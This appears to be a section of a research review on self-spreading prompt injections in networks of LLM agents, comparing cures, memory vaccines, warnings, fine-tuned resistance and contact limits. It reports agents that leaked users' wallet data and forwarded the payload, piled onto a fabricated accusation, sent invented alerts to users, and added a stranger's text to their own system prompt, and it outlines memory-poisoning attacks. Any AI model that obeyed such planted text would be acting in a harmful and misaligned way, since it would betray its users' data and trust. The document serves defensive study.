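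SOUL.md feeds the system prompt, so a payload there reaches the agent without being retrieved by a search. A cure would have to persuade the agent to delete the payload, as warned agents sometimes did in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. To keep spreading, the cure would also have to get each cured agent to persuade others, which is the kind of request that agents in those experiments were warned to refuse.

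Paraphrasing is another obstacle. The simulated agents copy an image exactly, including the pixel changes that give the cure its high score, but an agent that summarises text would probably lose any wording chosen for its score. The attack's payload can change too. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker told an agent to act as another agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back on its set-up. The agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and no trace of the attacker remained after the first hop. A cure matched to the original message might not match the questionnaire.

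FLP may have similar trouble with text, since it looks for agents that keep giving the same answer. Ma and colleagues did not test it on text-only networks. Such a test would have to track individual agents as well as the final result. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which presents a defence for text-based networks, has a suitable set-up. It measures both the share of agents that misbehave and the majority's performance on the task, under attacks through prompts, tools and memory.

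### Security norms on a live network

The closest example of a cure spreading as text comes from Microsoft, whose researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human users. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and could post in public forums, send private messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts. They already had weeks of conversation history before the tests.

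The platform was vulnerable to self-propagating messages. In one test, an agent received a single message with instructions to reveal its user's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed the data. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its user's data. After the attacks started a discussion, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these norms before anyone attacked them.

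Microsoft Research concludes that a small fraction of agents adopted security behaviour that limited how far attacks spread. Its account doesn't include infection rates before and after the manifesto or describe a comparison group without it. Agents might have refused for other reasons, such as having already seen the same attack. The agents echoed the manifesto's language, which is decent evidence that it influenced them but doesn't show how much protection it gave.

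The manifesto also spread differently from the image cure. Many agents could read the same top post, so it didn't have to stay intact through a long chain of retellings. Agents could also restate it in their own words without losing the point. A text cure would probably work better posted publicly than passed privately between agents, but it would then depend on agents reading the forum and trusting its posts.

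### When someone abuses the cure

Attackers can also abuse that trust. In another test on the same platform, the attacker posted nothing directly but got one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents also forwarded made-up security alerts to their human users.

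A false cure could do more damage than a false warning if agents let it change their instructions. Microsoft Research describes three fake accounts that contacted agents about an invented audit and vouched for one another. One of the agents added the attacker's text to its system prompt. An agent that rewrites its instructions to accept a genuine cure takes the same risk, because it has to judge from the message alone whether the sender is honest.

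Cowpox avoids part of this problem. Ordinary agents don't know that an image is a cure and don't have to trust it, so an attacker gains nothing by labelling an image as a cure. But the first method of making cures may let an attacker spread false claims, because it starts from the attacker's image, restores much of its original meaning and spreads the result. An attacker could add a jailbreak to an image that shows a false claim, so that the defenders remove the jailbreak but distribute the claim. Wu and colleagues did not test this. The second method should prevent it, because it starts from a harmless image in the defender's own collection.

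Operators could also restrict the channel between agents. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many hops a message can travel and how fast agents can send messages, quarantining suspected outbreaks, and recording where each message came from. A hop limit would stop both a payload and a cure that travels from agent to agent. An operator who wanted to use the limit and the cure together would have to exempt the cure, and attackers would then try to get the same exemption.

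## How do trained resistance and memory vaccines compare?

Nobody seems to have tested fine-tuning and a memory vaccine on the same model. The closest comparison, in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that fine-tuning helped far more than a notice in the system prompt. On AgentDojo, attacks on the open model Qwen3-8B succeeded 16.97% of the time before fine-tuning. Adding the notice lowered this to 14.75%, and fine-tuning the model as well lowered it to 1.05%.

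### Training on the model's own mistakes

The training data came from 402 recorded tasks in which an agent used tools such as a mail sender or a hotel booking service. The researchers planted instructions in 38% of the tool outputs, some malicious and others ordinary requests borrowed from unrelated tasks. At each step, they sampled three actions from the untrained model. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 these actions, the planted instructions and the correct action, and had it write a short piece of reasoning that restated the user's goal, pointed out the planted instructions and explained why the correct action was better than the mistakes.

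In one example, the user wanted a web page saved as a file, and a tool's output contained an instruction to create a folder in a sensitive system directory. One sampled action was to create the folder. Another was to ask the user for permission, which, according to the example's reasoning, still treats the planted text as a legitimate request.

Fine-tuning then raised the probability of both the reasoning C and the correct action a, given everything the agent had seen so far, H:

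L = −log π(C | H) − log π(a | H, C)

The notice told the model to go through the same three steps before acting. Wang and colleagues call it "a trigger rather than a defence", because it prompts the trained model to do what it has learned. The table shows attack success rates in AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Untrained | Untrained with notice | Trained with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.25% | 36.81% | 4.86% |
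| Slack (team chat) | 58.10% | 54.29% | 1.90% |
| Travel | 32.14% | 9.29% | 0% |
| Workspace | 1.79% | 3.04% | 0.17% |
| All 949 cases | 16.97% | 14.75% | 1.05% |

The notice's entire benefit came from the travel tasks, where successful attacks fell from 45 to 13. In the other three settings combined, they rose from 116 to 127.

The table has no column for the trained model without the notice, so we can't tell how much the 1.05% depends on combining training with the notice. Results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that training can work alone. Training cut the success rate on Llama from 7.59% to 1.26% without the notice, which the researchers used only with the Qwen models.

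The protection depends heavily on the model reasoning before it acts. Attacks on the trained Qwen model succeeded in 14.33% of cases when its reasoning was switched off. An operator who disables reasoning to save money could therefore lose most of the benefit without changing the weights.

Training also helped less against an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues trained the attacking model RL-Hammer separately against each version of Qwen3-8B and tested it on 100 short tool tasks. Training Qwen3-8B cut the attacker's success rate from 59.5% to 17.0%, a reduction of 71%, compared with 94% for the fixed attack on AgentDojo.

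Another version of the model was trained to restate the goal and point out the injection, but not on analyses of its own mistakes. It resisted RL-Hammer no better than the untrained model, with the attack succeeding in 65.0% of cases. Those two steps are most of what the notice tells a model to do, so it is less surprising that the notice did so little for the untrained model.

### Why a warning worked so much better elsewhere

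A short warning stopped nearly all infections in the memory-wipe chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues. The models in those chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are probably much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at applying a general instruction to an unfamiliar case, which likely explains part of the difference. Safety instructions also had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5 Turbo, another weak model, in the laboratory study.

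The attacks were different too. The warning described a request to pass something on, and every payload in the chains contained such a request. AgentDojo's standard attack is written as a message from the user and requests a single action, such as a payment. The notice told the model to look for injections but didn't explain how to tell a fake user message from a real one.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. In the chains, an agent counted as infected only if its files were likely to make it spread the payload. An agent that made the payment but told nobody would count as a success for the attacker on AgentDojo but as uninfected in the chains.

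A limit on reasoning may also have held the untrained model back by leaving too little room for the analysis requested in the notice. Wang and colleagues allowed 512 tokens of reasoning per step, after which the software inserted a sentence telling the model to act. Untrained Qwen3-8B reached this limit in at least half of its steps, while the trained model typically used 364 tokens.

So the results are compatible. A warning probably works best when the model is capable and the attack has an obvious feature to describe. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning would beat a good warning on a strong model.

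### From success rates to fan-out

Because R0 = dq, an outbreak can grow once the fan-out d exceeds 1/q. The table converts measured rates into this critical fan-out. A higher number means the network can have more contact before an outbreak can grow.

| Agent and attack | Measured rate | Critical fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fixed attack | 16.97% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with notice, fixed attack | 14.75% | 6.8 |
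| Qwen3-8B trained, with notice, fixed attack | 1.05% | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-Hammer | 59.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B trained, RL-Hammer | 17.0% | 5.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 78.8% | 1.3 |
| SecPO, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 8.8% | 11 |
| Unwarned agents in the chains, first hop | 61% | 1.6 |
| Warned Haiku agents, payload adapted to the warning | about 5% | 20 |

If these rates were true susceptibilities, the notice would have almost no effect on outbreaks, while training would stop nearly all of them unless the attacker adapted. A trained model facing an adaptive attacker would be about as vulnerable as an untrained model facing a fixed attack.

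But these numbers are only illustrations. The 95 is based on ten successful attacks, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives a range of roughly 50 to 200. More importantly, the AgentDojo and RL-Hammer rates don't measure how often an agent passes an attack on to others. In one published example, a user asks the trained agent to read a web page that contains an order to post the team's messages on an outside site. The agent refuses to post them, but quotes the planted text in its answer. AgentDojo counts this as a failed attack, but if another agent had asked for the page, that agent would now have the payload in its context.

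Another problem is that the figures for Meta-SecAlign and SecPO cover up to 800 attempts per case. If every attempt on SecPO had the same independent chance of success, 8.8% would correspond to a risk of about 0.012% per attempt and a critical fan-out of about 8,700. The critical fan-out for Meta-SecAlign would be about 520. If the attacker instead finds one payload that always works in 8.8% of situations, and that payload spreads, SecPO's critical fan-out is about 11. Chen and colleagues did not measure which assumption is closer to the truth.

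The two rates from the memory-wipe chains come closest to q because infection in those chains included a tendency to spread. However, the set-up probably raised both rates.

### Side by side

| | Trained resistance | Memory vaccine or warning |
|---|---|---|
| After a memory reset | Stays in the weights | A vaccine in the history disappears unless the operator adds it again, but a warning in a permanent file stays |
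| If an attacker can write to memory | The attacker can't change the weights but can still plant misleading memories | The attacker may delete, outweigh or contradict the protection |
| Updating for a new payload | Needs new attack examples, more training and a replacement model | Takes minutes once someone has identified the payload |
| Agents owned by others | A model's developer can protect all its customers, but a single operator can't | Each owner has to add it, though warned agents sometimes cured their partners |
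| Cost to cooperation | Unmeasured between agents; effects on ordinary tasks range from a clear loss to a gain | No measurable loss with vaccines, but large losses with general safety instructions |
| Evidence | Many tests with adaptive attacks, nearly all on single agents | Tests on groups of agents, but few of them and mostly with fixed attacks |

A vaccine can fade even without a reset, because some agents rank their memories by importance and let the less important ones decay. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could write memories that score highly and get agents to refer to them repeatedly, so that these memories persist while security constraints decay. An ordinary vaccine isn't designed to score highly, and an agent may rarely have reason to recall it.

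Attackers can also plant memories that closely resemble a vaccine. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) lists several memory attacks. *MemoryGraft* adds false records of successful experiences to an agent's long-term memory, which the agent later recalls and imitates on similar tasks. *MINJA* gets harmful records into memory through ordinary queries, so the attacker does not need direct access to the database. A third attack splits the harmful content into fragments that each look harmless.

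Trained resistance may not help much against such records, because a false memory of past success need not contain an instruction, and the training data described so far contain few if any such examples.

Agents can write to memory in many places. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 files or other stored items that agents could write to and that the software later put back into the agents' context. Of these, 26 entered through the user prompt, for example as a list of scheduled tasks, and five through the system prompt. Agents obeyed planted text more often when it came through the user prompt, though Zha and Wang give no figures for this while the developers work on fixes.

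This seems to conflict with the chain experiments, where a payload spread best from the file loaded into the system prompt. But the other files in those experiments did not load automatically, so automatic loading may matter more than which prompt the text enters. A warning in the system prompt may then have to compete with a payload that appears to come from the user. Zha and Wang propose sealing configuration files so that agents can't alter them. This would protect a warning from deletion but would not make the agent follow it.

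Context-based protection has its clearest advantage in updating. *AgentAntibody* (2026) describes a memory of attack patterns that can change after feedback on a single action. The system adds a pattern when a user reports a successful attack that no stored pattern matched, and revises a pattern when a user reports that it blocked an action by mistake. Operators can start with an empty memory or with a small "vaccine" of common attacks written by experts. However, feedback adds a pattern only after an attack has already succeeded against a user.

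Developers can train resistance faster by sharing attacks. Chen and colleagues released the injections their search found, and training on them lowered attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5 without any new search.

Fine-tuning improved one model's performance on ordinary tasks and reduced another's. After self-reflection training, Qwen3-8B completed 51.6% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, down from 60.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B improved from 27.8% to 37.1%. On AgentDyn, where agents must act on some instructions from tools, the trained Llama model completed six of 60 tasks, compared with seven before training and three for Meta-SecAlign. The models completed too few AgentDyn tasks to show much about how this training affects useful work, and none of these tests involved a colleague's request.

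The evidence that vaccines preserve cooperation comes from a single set of unusual requests tested by Peigné and colleagues. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents vaccination as better than instructions for both security and helpfulness, but it repeats their figures and adds no new test.

### A network with trained and warned agents

Imagine a company that can fine-tune its own agents but exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, whose owners will agree only to add a warning. Let t be the share of agents that are trained, with susceptibility q_t, and let q_w be the susceptibility of the rest. If agents meet at random,

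R = d[t × q_t + (1 − t) × q_w]

The table uses a fan-out of 10 and a rate of 1.05% for the trained agents. The other agents have either no protection (16.97%), a weak notice (14.75%) or a strong warning (5%). These rates come from different models and attacks, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

| Share trained | R, others unprotected | R, others with weak notice | R, others with strong warning |
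|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.70 | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Bringing R down to 1 requires training 44% of agents if the others have no protection and 35% if they have the weak notice. With the strong warning, it requires no training at this fan-out. At a fan-out of 30, however, it would require training about 42% of agents even with the strong warning.

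Assuming random mixing can underestimate R, because suppliers' agents may talk mostly to one another. Suppose half the agents are the company's and are trained, the other half are suppliers' agents with the weak notice, and every agent directs 80% of its exposures to its own group. The next-generation matrix then gives R = 1.19, compared with 0.79 under random mixing. Making the company's agents completely immune would lower R only to 1.18, because the outbreak can sustain itself among the suppliers' agents. The company would do better to help the suppliers improve their warning, since R falls below 1 once the warned agents' susceptibility drops to about 12%.

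The company could also warn its own trained agents, but the combined effect is hard to predict. Suppose training and a warning each stop 90% of infections. If their failures are independent, 1% of infections get past both, but if they fail on the same payloads, 10% do and the warning adds nothing.

### A matched experiment

Wu and colleagues, the Tencent team behind RogueHandoff-20, propose matched runs under four conditions: training only, isolation only, both and neither. The training would aim to make agents resist other agents' unsafe plans, and isolation would remove communication channels that the agents are not supposed to have. They would record how much harm each measure prevents, how quickly operators contain a problem, how often false alarms occur and how much legitimate collaboration suffers.

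They also want a record of which agent read which material and what it then did. Without it, independent misbehavior caused by a shared task could look like transmission.

The four conditions are useful because training should mainly change q and isolation should mainly change d. If the effects are independent, they multiply. Suppose, for example, that R is 6 with neither measure, 1.5 with training and 2 with isolation. Training cuts R to a quarter and isolation cuts it to a third, so both together should give 0.5, which would stop an outbreak that neither measure could stop alone. A measured value well above 0.5 would mean the two measures partly prevent the same infections.

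This design has no vaccines or warnings. Running each condition with no added text, with a memory vaccine and with a warning would give 12 arms. One would be a trained model with no added text, the combination missing from the Qwen results. The experiment would also need a control memory, an invented record of routine work as long as the vaccine, to test whether the vaccine's content matters. It would need a control model too, a copy fine-tuned on the same tasks without planted instructions, to separate resistance from the general effects of extra training.

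A test comparing trained resistance with memory vaccines should use a payload that copies itself and give the attacker the same budget to adapt it to each arm. Resetting memory halfway through would show which protections last. Legitimate requests to pass something on should appear throughout the runs to reveal false alarms.

The experiment would need only about 280 independent exposures per arm, or some 3,400 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a susceptibility of 1% from one of 5%. It would need more if results depended strongly on the payload, because repeated tests of the same payload would not be independent.

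### Limiting contact

The experiment should include isolation because it can lower d regardless of how the model behaves. With a susceptibility of 16.97%, untrained and unwarned agents would have an R of at most 0.85 if each infected agent could expose no more than five others. Operators can limit exposure by restricting who may message whom or by quarantining infected agents sooner.

Wu and colleagues tested agent containers that shared a network by default. When they switched off the receiving container's network, it could no longer read the other container's data, but it could still run local commands. Harbor, another system they tested, gives each project its own network, and a direct attempt to read one project's data from another failed.

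Limits like these also work on payloads that neither a trained nor a warned agent would recognise, such as enthusiasm for the number 613. They don't protect an agent that an outsider attacks directly, and they block useful messages along with harmful ones. A team whose members need to talk to 20 colleagues can't adopt a limit of five, so it would have to lower q instead.
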